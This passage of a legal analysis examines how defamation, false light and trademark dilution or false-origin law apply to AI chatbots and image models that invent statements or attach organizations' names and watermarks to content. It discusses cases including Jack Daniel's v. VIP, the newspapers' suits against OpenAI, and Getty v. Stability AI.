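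PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026) reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable on May 28, 2026 for AI Overviews that falsely linked companies to fraud. After the companies sent Google a formal warning, a search on February 10 still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that the judges disagreed because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal. The US rules on actual malice do not apply in Germany, so the decision helps American claimants more on disclaimers than on fault.

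### False light

In many US states, the target of a fake that is offensive but doesn't damage her reputation can sue for false light, a privacy claim that compensates her for the distress a false portrayal causes. She must usually show that the defendant gave the portrayal wide publicity, that it would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. A message to one person is ordinarily not enough, so a chatbot's answer to a single user rarely qualifies.

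False light can cover portrayals that defamation may not. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), a reporter described a widow's face and manner as though he had interviewed her, when she had not been at home. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's award, although being interviewed is not shameful. An AI-generated interview with a grieving mother might support a similar claim. A flattering fake, such as one of a candidate rescuing a child, is less likely to be "highly offensive".

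People misquoted by accident, like the commentators in Vandermeersch's articles, would struggle to prove fault. Failing to check a fact is not by itself reckless in US law, although ignoring obvious reasons to doubt it can be. People misquoted this way might do better with an ordinary defamation claim based on negligence, if the invented words made them look bad.

Courts in Texas, Florida, Colorado, Minnesota and North Carolina have refused to recognize false light, mainly because it overlaps with defamation and could restrict speech. Tennessee's highest court accepted it in West v. Media General Convergence (2001). Starbuck cites that decision to show that emotional distress is enough for damages. Companies generally can't bring the claim, since it protects personal feelings.

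Defamation and false light claims over a sexualized image can both fail if everybody knows the image is AI-generated. For example, someone who sees a user ask Grok to undress a woman in a photograph learns nothing false about her, however degrading the image is. She needs a law against making or sharing such images, whether or not they deceive anyone.

### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson thinks existing defamation law is adequate for chatbots. Drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, he would hold a developer liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the developer learned of the statement and continued to publish it when it could have corrected the error. Volokh compares a developer who continues to publish to a property owner who leaves defamatory graffiti on his wall after hearing about it. Dickinson distrusts special laws for new technology because large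 companies help write them and the laws soon go out of date. As a warning, he cites New York's ban on women operating elevators before 7 a.m.

Before the Walters ruling, a commentary from the think tank AEI warned that suing an AI company could become a "fool's errand" if OpenAI's arguments succeeded, and they did. A design-defect claim requires expensive evidence that a better design was available, and Walters produced none. Dickinson's history of the elevator helps claimants somewhat, because it shows judges treating industry custom as relevant to reasonable care but not decisive. An "industry-leading" developer could therefore still be negligent if it had ignored an affordable way to check accusations against named people.

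Holding developers liable after notice is more promising, but it suits chatbots less well than graffiti, which stays the same until someone removes it. A chatbot composes each answer anew, so Google could block the story about the shooting and its system might still invent a burglary the next day. Notice also comes too late for anyone harmed by the first false answer.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) urged the Georgia court to borrow from product liability and the law on responsibility for agents when judging fault. That might help private people. A legislature can't abolish the fault requirement, though, because the Supreme Court derives it from the First Amendment, at least for speech on public matters. Existing law seems adequate against deliberate fakers and developers who ignore specific complaints, but it offers little to someone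 who loses a job over one false answer that nobody had reported.

### What a winner gets

A successful claimant gets money for lost income, damaged reputation and distress, plus punitive damages in serious cases. A claimant who can't prove a financial loss may have to rely on presumed damages or on her own account of how the fake affected her.

US courts rarely order a defendant to publish a retraction, so claimants usually obtain one by asking or as part of a settlement. Many states' retraction laws limit what a claimant can recover if she didn't request one, as happened to Walters. A prompt letter that lists each false statement also helps to prove fault if the defendant repeats any of them. A newspaper's correction can reach roughly the same readers as the error, but a chatbot's developer would have to identify the users who received the false answer and may not have kept the records.

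American judges have traditionally refused to ban defamatory speech in advance, but many will now prohibit a defendant from repeating a specific statement once a court has found it false. The Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

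## Trademark dilution by tarnishment

US courts are reluctant to ban speech in defamation cases, but a ban on further use is the normal remedy for trademark dilution. The owner of a famous mark can get one without proving a false statement, carelessness, financial loss or public confusion between the marks, even though preventing confusion is the main purpose of trademark law. Dilution law covers blurring, which weakens a famous mark's distinctiveness, as well as tarnishment.

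### Why some marks get protection without confusion

If a stranger sells running shoes under Nike's name, buyers may think Nike made them, and Nike can sue for infringement. A piano maker using the Kodak name might confuse nobody, but when Congress created a federal dilution claim, the House committee gave Kodak pianos, Buick aspirin and Dupont shoes as examples of what it wanted to stop.

In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue, Inc.* (2003), the Supreme Court traced trademark dilution to a 1927 article by Frank Schechter, who argued that the only rational reason to protect a trademark was to keep it unique. He relied on a German case in which the owner of Odol, a well-known mouthwash, objected to steel products with the same name. The German court reasoned that the name would lose its selling power if everyone used it. Massachusetts passed the first state dilution law in 1947, and that law also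 covered injury to business reputation. About 25 states had dilution laws by 1995.

Congress dropped a dilution provision from a 1988 bill because of concerns about free speech. It later added exceptions for noncommercial use and some comparative advertising, and passed the Federal Trademark Dilution Act of 1995 after a one-day hearing at which nobody opposed it.

### Victor's Little Secret

In 1998 Victor and Cathy Moseley opened Victor's Secret, a shop in a strip mall in Elizabethtown, Kentucky, that sold adult videos, novelties and some lingerie. An army colonel who saw its advertisement was offended because he thought it used a reputable company's trademark to sell "unwholesome, tawdry merchandise", and he sent a copy to Victoria's Secret. The Moseleys changed the name to Victor's Little Secret, but Victoria's Secret sued anyway.

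The lower courts ordered the Moseleys to stop using the name because it tarnished Victoria's Secret, although the trial judge had found no likelihood of confusion. The Supreme Court reversed in 2003. Because the 1995 Act applied to a use that "causes dilution", the Court held that an owner had to prove actual dilution, though not lost sales.

The Supreme Court also held that reminding people of a famous mark is not enough to prove dilution. Drivers who see "greatest snow on earth" on a Utah license plate may think of the circus that calls itself "the greatest show on earth" without necessarily thinking any differently of it. The colonel also connected the two shops, but he blamed the Moseleys and thought no worse of Victoria's Secret.

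Trademark owners complained that actual dilution was too hard to prove. The International Trademark Association told a House committee that by the time an owner can measure the damage, an injunction does much less good. Justice Kennedy had made a similar point in his concurrence. In the Trademark Dilution Revision Act of 2006, Congress made *likely* dilution sufficient and expressly included tarnishment. The Supreme Court had doubted that the earlier Act covered tarnishment.

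### What the owner must prove, and what it gets

*Title 15* of the U.S. Code defines tarnishment as an association that arises because a mark or trade name resembles a famous mark, and that "harms the reputation of the famous mark". The famous mark's owner therefore has to prove fame, similarity and likely harm.

A mark is famous if the general consuming public of the United States widely recognizes it as a sign of who supplies a product or service. Judges consider how widely the mark has been advertised, how much the owner sells under it, how many people actually recognize it, and whether it is registered. It must have become famous before the defendant started using the challenged mark. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, asks whether the mark is a "household name" and has given Tiffany, Polaroid and Rolls Royce as examples. "Niche fame" among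 specialists or enthusiasts doesn't count.

Courts have applied the similarity requirement strictly. According to the blog of Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet, a Pennsylvania federal court held in 2024 that an advertiser can't cause dilution by associating two products with different names. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, approved a similarity standard for dilution at least as demanding as the one for infringement.

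Congress excluded news reporting and commentary, noncommercial use of a mark, and fair use from dilution claims. Fair use includes comparing products in an advertisement and parodying or criticizing the famous mark's owner, but it doesn't protect someone who uses the mark as a brand for his own goods. For example, a comedian can mock a whiskey in a sketch, but he has a weaker defense if he sells a product under the mocking name.

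An owner who wins gets an injunction. The owner can get money only if the defendant willfully intended to harm the famous mark's reputation and first used the offending mark after October 6, 2006, and even then the judge has discretion. The money consists of the owner's losses, the defendant's profits and the costs of the case, according to the IT Law Wiki, with attorney's fees in exceptional cases. The judge can also order the destruction of the offending goods. Statutory damages are not available for dilution alone. Many defendants only wanted to sell something or make a joke, so most successful owners can probably expect only an injunction.

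### Bad Spaniels at the Supreme Court

The leading case on tarnishment is about a squeaky dog toy. In 2014 VIP Products, which makes toys that parody bottles of beer, wine and liquor, introduced Bad Spaniels. The toy has the shape and black label of a Jack Daniel's bottle, but replaces "Old No. 7 Brand Tennessee Sour Mash Whiskey" with "Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet" and has "43% POO BY VOL." lower down. A disclaimer on the back denies any connection with the distillery.

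Jack Daniel's demanded that VIP stop selling the toy, and VIP sued for a ruling that it had done nothing wrong. After a four-day trial in 2017, Judge Stephen McNamee found that the toy infringed and tarnished the whiskey's marks. He issued a permanent injunction in 2018.

The Ninth Circuit overturned this in 2020. It relied on the Rogers test for the infringement claim. The test comes from Ginger Rogers's suit over the title of Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. Under it, a title or other expressive use of a mark doesn't infringe unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. The court thought the toy's joke made it an expressive work. It also treated the joke as a noncommercial use, which ended the tarnishment claim.

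In June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. According to the official summary in Justia's *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the Rogers test does not apply when a company uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods, and VIP had conceded that it used Bad Spaniels that way. Justice Kagan contrasted this with the pop song "Barbie Girl", in which the band used the doll's name to sing about the doll, not to identify who made the record. The Court took no position on whether the Rogers test is sound in other cases.

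The Court rejected the noncommercial-use defence for a similar reason. Congress had denied the fair-use exclusion to parodies that are also used as brands, and that limit would be pointless if every parody counted as noncommercial. But the Court didn't decide whether the toy had harmed the reputation of Jack Daniel's.

The case returned to Judge McNamee, and both sides agreed that he could decide it on the 2017 trial record. In January 2025 he found that the toy was unlikely to confuse anyone but tarnished the whiskey's marks by associating them with dog feces. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Bad Spaniels, Good Law?* that the jokes that protected VIP from the infringement claim also supported the finding of tarnishment. McNamee again issued a permanent injunction.

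### Comparing the marks one by one

On August 4, 2026, in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered judgment for VIP. It held that Judge McNamee had made a legal error by treating the whiskey's marks as a group. A judge must instead identify the counterpart on VIP's toy to each whiskey mark that the owner has proved famous, and ask whether that counterpart is likely to harm the famous mark.

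| On the whiskey | On the toy | Could it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack Daniel's" | "Bad Spaniels" | Yes, but the new name doesn't mention excrement |
| Bottle and label design | Similar bottle and label design | Yes, but the design isn't offensive in itself |
| "Old No. 7" | "Old No. 2" | No, because Jack Daniel's didn't prove that "Old No. 7" is famous |
| "40% ALC. BY VOL." | "43% POO BY VOL." | No, because the whiskey's wording isn't a trademark |

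The company has held "Old No. 7" as a trademark since 1904 and displays it prominently on the label. But its evidence of fame concerned the whiskey or the brand as a whole. That evidence included sales of more than 75 million cases since 1997 and surveys in which about 98% of people recognized the brand when prompted. None of this showed people would know "Old No. 7" on its own. The judges held that one mark's fame doesn't make another mark famous. They cited an earlier case in which the apple and grapes in the Fruit of the Loom logo had no independent strength.

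This left out the toy's two most explicit jokes. The result seems a little artificial, since a shopper who reads "Bad Spaniels" can hardly avoid seeing "Old No. 2" just below it. But Congress defined tarnishment as harm from an association that arises from similarity to a famous mark, and "Old No. 2" resembles a mark that wasn't shown to be famous.

The Ninth Circuit also accepted that an inoffensive name can tarnish a famous mark if the seller uses it on something pornographic, illegal or badly made. It considered all the toilet jokes together and still found too little evidence of harm, so the mark-by-mark test probably didn't decide the case by itself.

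### Why general psychology was not enough

Jack Daniel's relied on a marketing expert, Itamar Simonson, who used a model of memory as a network of linked ideas, in which thinking of a brand brings other words and images to mind. Simonson first argued that the toy makes people think of Jack Daniel's, which was easy to accept because the joke depends on it. He then argued that the toy adds defecation to the network around the whiskey, and cited research showing that people feel disgust towards food and drink that they associate with feces. He accepted that nobody would think the whiskey contained feces, but said that the association affects how they see the brand through a "largely unconscious process".

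Simonson had not studied how anyone reacted to Bad Spaniels. The Ninth Circuit held that his research at most concerned feces and things people eat or drink, whereas Bad Spaniels is a dog toy. It called his claim that the difference didn't matter "pure conjecture".

An owner can sometimes rely on the marks themselves instead of a survey or an expert, for instance if the defendant's brand name is plainly offensive. Jack Daniel's couldn't rely on the marks because it had conceded that the words "Bad Spaniels" don't refer to defecation, and it had based its case on Simonson. The law firm Fenwick, in *Ninth Circuit Rules that Dilution Is Mark by Mark*, advises owners to obtain evidence about the particular product and how consumers come across it.

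Simonson had also ignored the parody. The Supreme Court's ruling prevented VIP from using parody as a complete defence, but the Ninth Circuit held that judges should still consider it when assessing harm. A successful parody reminds people of the original while making clear that it isn't the original. People who get the joke are less likely to hold it against the company being mocked. The Ninth Circuit drew on a 1996 case in which the maker of Spam failed to stop the Muppets' producers from using a character called Spa'am.

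The judges faulted Simonson for not testing his theory, yet their own reasoning relied on common sense about how people react to jokes. If the association really is unconscious, recognizing the joke may not prevent it. Still, Jack Daniel's had the burden of proof, and the experiments with pornographic film posters suggest that Simonson's theory is too simple. The parody argument would not help defend an imitation that people mistake for the company's own work.

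Goldman, in *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks* (2026), expects trademark owners to struggle if this standard remains. He finds it "mind-blowing" how much Jack Daniel's has spent on a lawsuit over a toy that would otherwise have had trivial sales and publicity, and thinks the spending makes sense only as a way to intimidate future parodists. A small company without VIP's persistence would probably have withdrawn the toy long before 2026.

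### The Sixth Circuit's presumption about sex

Owners of famous marks can prove tarnishment more easily in the Sixth Circuit when the other mark is used to sell sex-related products. The Moseleys' case returned to that court after Congress changed the law, and in *V Secret Catalogue, Inc. v. Moseley* (2010) the majority upheld the injunction even though Victoria's Secret had added no new evidence. It held that judges should presume a new mark used to sell such products is likely to tarnish a famous mark if the public clearly associates the two. The defendant must then produce contrary evidence, such as a survey or customer testimony, and the Moseleys had none.

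The majority admitted that the harm to Victoria's Secret was "somewhat speculative". It relied on eight earlier federal rulings against sexual uses of famous marks, including one over a pornographic site called VelVeeda, and on the House committee's complaint that the Supreme Court had placed an "undue burden" on trademark holders. Judge Gibbons agreed with the result but preferred to call it a strong inference rather than a presumption.

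Judge Moore dissented, arguing that Congress had changed the harm an owner must prove from actual to likely but had not moved the burden of proof to the defendant. She read "likely" to mean probable, and the only evidence of a bad reaction still came from the colonel, whose opinion of Victoria's Secret hadn't changed. She added that a rule that assumes sexual associations damage a brand's reputation is a poor fit for a company whose own advertising is about sex.

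McCarthy (2010), a leading trademark scholar, sided with Moore, writing in *A First Look by Tom McCarthy* that the majority had created its presumption "out of thin air". I think Moore was right. The majority's rule rests on a prediction about how consumers react to sex, and the poster experiments, published several years later, found little support for it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Moseleys' appeal in 2011. *Supreme Court Won't Disturb New Test for Trademark "Dilution" Claims* (2011), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, called this an indirect endorsement. That is an overstatement, because the Court turns down most appeals without judging whether the lower court was right. The Ninth Circuit has now held that the burden of proving likely dilution always stays with the trademark owner. But it also gave pornography as an example of a context that may tarnish a mark, so it remains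 unsettled how much evidence an owner needs in a pornography case on the West Coast.

### The free speech question

VIP also argued that the ban on tarnishment violates the First Amendment, and the federal government joined the case to defend the law. McNamee held that VIP had raised the argument too late. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide the question because VIP had already won. Tushnet had filed a brief in the appeal for a group of law professors, arguing that the ban is unconstitutional.

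The main argument against the ban on tarnishment draws on Matal v. Tam (2017) and Iancu v. Brunetti (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down rules against registering disparaging or scandalous trademarks because they discriminated by viewpoint. Tarnishment law also seems to treat flattering and unflattering associations differently. It may restrict speakers more, since a company that can't register a name can usually keep using it, while an injunction forces it to stop. Supporters can reply that the law covers only commercial brands that resemble another company's famous one, and exempts news, criticism and noncommercial speech. Courts may resolve the question if a future defendant raises it in time.

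### Most targets have no famous mark

Tarnishment claims help only the owners of household names. The principal in the faked recording, the voice actor whose voice was cloned and the shop assistant in the fake confession have no mark at all. Wolf River Electric, the solar contractor suing Google, has a name its customers know, but a contractor known mainly in its own region has at best niche fame. A national newspaper might qualify, but most local ones would not.

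Being well known as a person isn't enough for a dilution claim, because the public has to recognize the name as identifying the owner's goods or services. Nearly every American may recognize a president's name without connecting it to anything for sale. An entertainer who sells perfume or concert tickets under her name has a better chance, but the general public, not just her fans, would still need to recognize it as a mark for those products.

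Some state dilution laws require fame only within the state, which could help a large regional company. However, a defendant with a valid federal registration for the offending mark is immune from those state claims. An organization without a famous mark can still sue for infringement if somebody uses its name, but it must prove that the public is likely to be confused.

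## AI output that carries an organization's name or mark

AI systems put an organization's name or mark on things it didn't make in two main ways, usually without the user asking them to. A chatbot credits a publisher with text the publisher never wrote, or an image model adds a company's watermark to a picture the company had nothing to do with.

Both errors come from training. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so when a question mentions a newspaper, the model can produce a headline in that newspaper's style, whether or not the newspaper published it. An image model such as Stable Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the request. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, explains that the model doesn't store its training pictures,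 but that training on them shapes what it draws. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a grey banner with its name across every picture on its websites and supplies copies without the banner only to customers who buy a licence. A model trained on enough pictures copied from those websites sometimes draws the banner.

### Articles that the newspapers never published

The New York Times's December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft was mostly about copyright, but it also objected to text falsely attributed to the Times. IPWatchdog's *New York Times Takes on OpenAI, Microsoft* (2024) describes several examples. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's technology, made up a paragraph of a Times article, with quotations from Moira Forbes that appear neither in the article nor anywhere else online. It also listed 15 heart-healthy foods supposedly taken from a Times article that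 didn't mention 12 of them. Another answer credited the Times with an invented headline linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

Eight regional newspapers sued the same companies in April 2024. According to TorrentFreak's *Newspapers Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement and 'Fake News' Hallucinations*, they alleged that ChatGPT harms their reputations by linking them to fake news. In one of their examples, a chatbot claimed that the Chicago Tribune recommended an infant lounger that the manufacturer had recalled after several babies died. In another, a chatbot claimed that The Denver Post had published research showing that smoking can cure asthma.

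The newspapers sued for trademark dilution instead of defamation, which would have required them to prove fault. They argued that the companies had tarnished their famous marks by putting them on inaccurate, low-quality writing.

### The dilution claims against OpenAI

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York ruled on the first motions to dismiss in the newspapers' cases (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). His dilution ruling covered the claims of four of the regional papers, the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News and The Denver Post. It didn't cover the Times, though news reports often treat it as a win for the Times on dilution. OpenAI and Microsoft had not asked him to dismiss the Times's dilution claim, so that claim continued.

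OpenAI contested only whether those four names were famous. Stein held that the papers had alleged enough by claiming more than a century of circulation each, readers in all 50 states, and 30 Pulitzer Prizes between them. That was a reasonable ruling on a motion to dismiss, but fame would have been harder to prove at trial, because Pulitzers reflect journalists' opinion of The Denver Post and don't show whether shoppers in Florida have heard of it.

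The four papers also sued under New York's dilution law, which protects distinctive marks and doesn't require nationwide fame. Microsoft argued that the law in effect regulated business in other states, which the Constitution restricts. Stein disagreed, because the law covers marks used on goods sold or transported in New York and doesn't favour New York companies over outsiders. State law may therefore be more practical for a regional publisher, although New York's dilution law provides only for an injunction.

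Because OpenAI argued only about fame, Stein never reached what I think is the hardest question in these cases, whether fair use protects a chatbot's use of a newspaper's name. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot writing "according to the Chicago Tribune" is only referring to the newspaper. The Tribune could reply that the text is OpenAI's own product and that the Tribune's name is a false brand on it, which fair use doesn't protect. The newspapers' argument seems stronger when the chatbot invents the whole article than when it garbles a sentence from a real one.

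No court answered that question, because the newspapers gave up their dilution claims. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, which made it much harder to hold a company responsible for its customers' copyright infringement, so the newspapers had to revise their copyright claims. The New York Times also offered to drop its dilution claim "in the interest of judicial economy" in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on June 25, and OpenAI did not oppose this. The regional papers made the same offer, according to *Daily News plaintiffs follow New York Times' strategy* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

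Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, reported Judge Stein's ruling on August 6. Stein refused to let the newspapers add new copyright theories against Microsoft. He also dismissed their dilution claims with prejudice, so they can't bring those claims again. The newspapers had dropped the dilution claims themselves, and the order, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, contains no finding that those claims were weak.

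The newspapers have said only that they wanted to streamline the case, but money probably had a lot to do with their decision. A dilution claim would ordinarily have won them only an injunction, and a survey to prove that Americans recognize The Mercury News would have been an expensive distraction. The publishers suing OpenAI assert copyright in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified for the ordinary minimum of $750 in statutory damages, the total would be $8.1 billion. As of early November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling on copyright.

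### Mashable and the other Ziff Davis brands

The online publisher Ziff Davis brought a similar claim over seven of its marks. In December 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025) allowed the claim for Mashable and dismissed it for CNET, ZDNET, PCMag, Lifehacker, BabyCenter and IGN.

Mashable differed from the other six because Ziff Davis stated in its complaint that Mashable won its readers and awards "under the MASHABLE Mark", and didn't state this for the others. Stein held that fame has to belong to the mark, and that facts about a popular publication don't establish it. Mashable was not obviously the best known of the seven. It averaged 12.9 million visitors a month, while the others ranged from 3.2 million to 23.9 million.

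This is rather formal, since it is hard to see what other name CNET's readers could know it by. Stein also had better reasons. Ziff Davis had given no advertising figures for any mark, and had reported revenue for groups of publications, not for each one. In the Jack Daniel's case eight months later, the Ninth Circuit also required an owner to prove the fame of each mark separately. A publisher with several titles now has good reason to collect separate evidence for each.

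Ziff Davis later dropped its dilution claims too. Stein dismissed them with prejudice for the older models in the case and without prejudice for nine newer ones, including GPT-5, for which he had put the claims on hold. Ziff Davis could therefore still sue over false credits in the newer models' answers.

### False designation of origin

A publisher that sues for false designation of origin doesn't have to show that its mark is famous or even registered. The main US trademark statute allows this claim against anyone who uses a name or mark commercially in a way that is likely to confuse people about where a product came from, or whether an organization is connected with it or approved it. A local newspaper or a regional contractor can therefore sue if it can prove likely confusion. A successful claimant can get an injunction and, at the judge's discretion, the defendant's profits and compensation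 for its own losses.

The main obstacle to a false-origin claim is Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003). Dastar had copied an old television series whose copyright had expired and sold it on video under its own name. The Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever thought up their content, because otherwise authors could use trademark law to get a permanent copyright. So a publisher can't use this claim against a chatbot that repeats the publisher's reporting without credit.

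In the reverse situation, called "passing off", a counterfeiter sells his own handbag as a Gucci and so misstates who produced it. A chatbot that writes an article and puts The Guardian's name on it looks much more like the counterfeiter than like Dastar. A developer can still argue that a false byline is only a mistake about authorship, which Dastar leaves to other areas of law. The early rulings have gone against developers on this point, but only on motions to dismiss.

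One of those rulings came in Advance Local Media v. Cohere. In February 2025, a group of publishers, including The Guardian, The Atlantic and Forbes, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company that mainly serves businesses. In one of their examples, a user asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the 2023 massacre at the Nova music festival in Israel. Cohere's model produced an article under The Guardian's name that confused the massacre with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' trademark claims, so they can try to prove that such answers confuse readers.

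Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster made similar claims in lawsuits against the AI search company Perplexity, filed in September 2025, and OpenAI, filed in March 2026. They object to invented text under their names and, in Perplexity's case, also to real entries with parts missing. Incomplete entries are a subtler problem because most of the words are Britannica's, but a reader who sees the name will assume that its editors chose to leave the rest out. Such misattribution may harm a reference publisher more than a newspaper, since people consult reference works to settle what is true.

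Publishers can also weaken their case by showing that a chatbot credited them correctly. Along with dilution, the Times and the regional papers had sued for misappropriation of "hot news", a narrow state-law claim against a competitor that takes fresh reporting and sells it as its own. Stein dismissed that claim in April 2025, partly because the newspapers' own example queries named the article or publisher. He made the same point about Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, saying that its recommendations would have had little value to users without its name. The Times may well have lost commissions when ChatGPT repeated those recommendations without Wirecutter's shopping links, but Stein treated that as a matter for copyright law.

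### Getty Images in London

Getty's British case against Stability AI is the only one of these disputes that has gone through a full trial. Getty sued over both copyright and its trademarks, but it had dropped much of the copyright case by the end of the trial in June 2025. It accepted that it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It also dropped its claim over copied pictures in the output because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim.

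Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on November 4, 2025. More than half of the roughly 200 pages dealt with trademarks, including about 30 on whether anyone in Britain had received a picture with a watermark. Getty had generated examples itself, sometimes by using captions copied from its own website as prompts. Such prompts make a watermark more likely, and ordinary users are unlikely to use them. Smith accepted that at least some real users had seen watermarks from the early versions of Stable Diffusion. She found no such evidence for the later versions, SD XL and 1.6, so Getty lost on those.

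She then had to decide who was responsible for the watermarks. Academic researchers had designed the model's architecture, and some of them, with the company Runway, had released the early versions on public websites. Smith held Stability responsible for those versions only where people had used them through Stability's own services, the DreamStudio website and an API for software developers. Stability would not have been liable if someone had downloaded the same model from the researchers' page and generated the same watermark.

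Stability also argued that users were responsible, since the model makes a picture only when someone writes a prompt. Smith rejected this. Users can choose a picture's subject but not its watermark, which hardly anyone wants. Stability had chosen to train on watermarked pictures and could have filtered them out. This seems right to me, and the reasoning should apply equally to a chatbot that adds a newspaper's name to something it made up. It would not help much if a user asked for a fake Tribune front page, because that user chose the mark.

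Getty won on a few examples. British law forbids a company to use an identical mark on identical goods or services, even if no one is confused, and some watermarks from iStock, another Getty brand, were clear enough to count as identical. For watermarks that were only similar, Getty had to show likely confusion. Smith thought some people would assume Getty had licensed its pictures to Stability for training, and found infringement there too. But she described her findings as historic and extremely limited, and said there was no way to know how many such watermarks real users had received.

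Getty's tarnishment claim failed. In Britain, the owner of a mark with a reputation can object to a use that damages that reputation, much as the owner of a famous mark can in the United States. Reputation is easier to establish than fame, and Stability agreed that Getty's marks had one. Getty argued that its name could appear on pornographic or otherwise offensive pictures, but it had no real-world examples of users receiving such a picture with a Getty watermark, and Smith would not infer damage from what the model might produce. She also rejected Getty's argument that the watermarks made its marks less distinctive, because Getty had no evidence that they had changed customers' behavior.

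In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question of whether the model itself is an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. That question doesn't affect her rulings on the marks.

### Getty Images in California

Getty had also sued Stability in Delaware in 2023. It withdrew that case in August 2025 and filed a new one in California the same day. On April 23, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the Northern District of California allowed all of Getty's trademark claims, including dilution, to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*).

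Thompson was ruling only on Getty's complaint, which alleged that several users had reported distorted versions of its watermark. She thought that people who saw them might be confused "to some extent", which was enough at that stage, and she didn't ask how often it happened. Her California ruling therefore doesn't contradict the British one, which Smith made after hearing the evidence.

To show that its name is famous, Getty claimed 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers. It did not say how many Americans recognize the name. Thompson inferred that the general public plausibly does, because Getty has used the name since 1995 and newspapers and magazines print it beside photographs every day. But Getty's customers are mostly media companies, advertising agencies and other businesses, so the name may have only niche fame. Thompson also cited a case in which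 Pinterest, with 25 million monthly users, failed to prove at trial that its mark was a household name.

Stability argued that Getty had repackaged a copyright claim, which Dastar forbids. Thompson disagreed, reasoning that the pictures subscribers pay for are Stability's own goods and that a Getty watermark misleads people about where they came from. She cited the Cohere ruling in support.

US copyright law prohibits false copyright information, such as a wrong credit line, only if the defendant intended to help or hide infringement. Getty's complaint suggested that the watermarks were accidental by-products of training, so Thompson dismissed Getty's claim under this rule and gave Getty until May 7 to rewrite it. Accident is a much weaker defence to trademark infringement, because a company can infringe a mark without meaning to.

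Getty's dilution claim probably became harder in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit decided the Jack Daniel's case, which binds Thompson. Getty will have to show which of its eight registered marks is famous and which part of the garbled watermark resembles that mark. Heavy smearing makes Getty look careless, but it also makes the watermark less similar to the mark.

### What a later claimant would have to prove

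A company can start a case with screenshots of its own tests. In Ziff Davis's lawsuit, OpenAI objected that only the publisher's lawyers or experts had prompted ChatGPT to produce the offending text. Judge Stein, who was considering a copyright-information claim, replied that if ChatGPT had done it for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly done it for others. Such tests may not be enough at trial, as Getty found in London, because the claimant needs evidence about real users.

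The developer usually has that evidence in its logs of users' conversations. In March 2026 a magistrate judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers wanted to search them for copied articles, but a claimant could search similar logs for its own name and check whether it had published what the chatbot attributed to it. Suppose one answer in 100,000 credits an invented story to the Tribune. A lawyer who typed 1,000 questions would probably find none, but 88 million logs would contain about 880.

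A claimant can demand logs only once its case is under way, and by then the developer may have deleted many of them. For part of the newspapers' case, OpenAI had to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that continuing duty in October 2025, with the publishers' agreement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content. These are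 only accusations, but they show how much a claimant depends on the developer. It makes sense to send a written request to preserve logs as soon as the false credits are discovered.

A claimant that can't get logs can still estimate how often the error happens by repeatedly asking the system questions that ordinary people might ask. The questions should not quote the claimant's own headlines, and the claimant should record the date and model version. The version matters because Getty won on old versions of Stable Diffusion and lost on newer ones. If 1,000 ordinary questions produce no false credits, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 false credits in every million answers.

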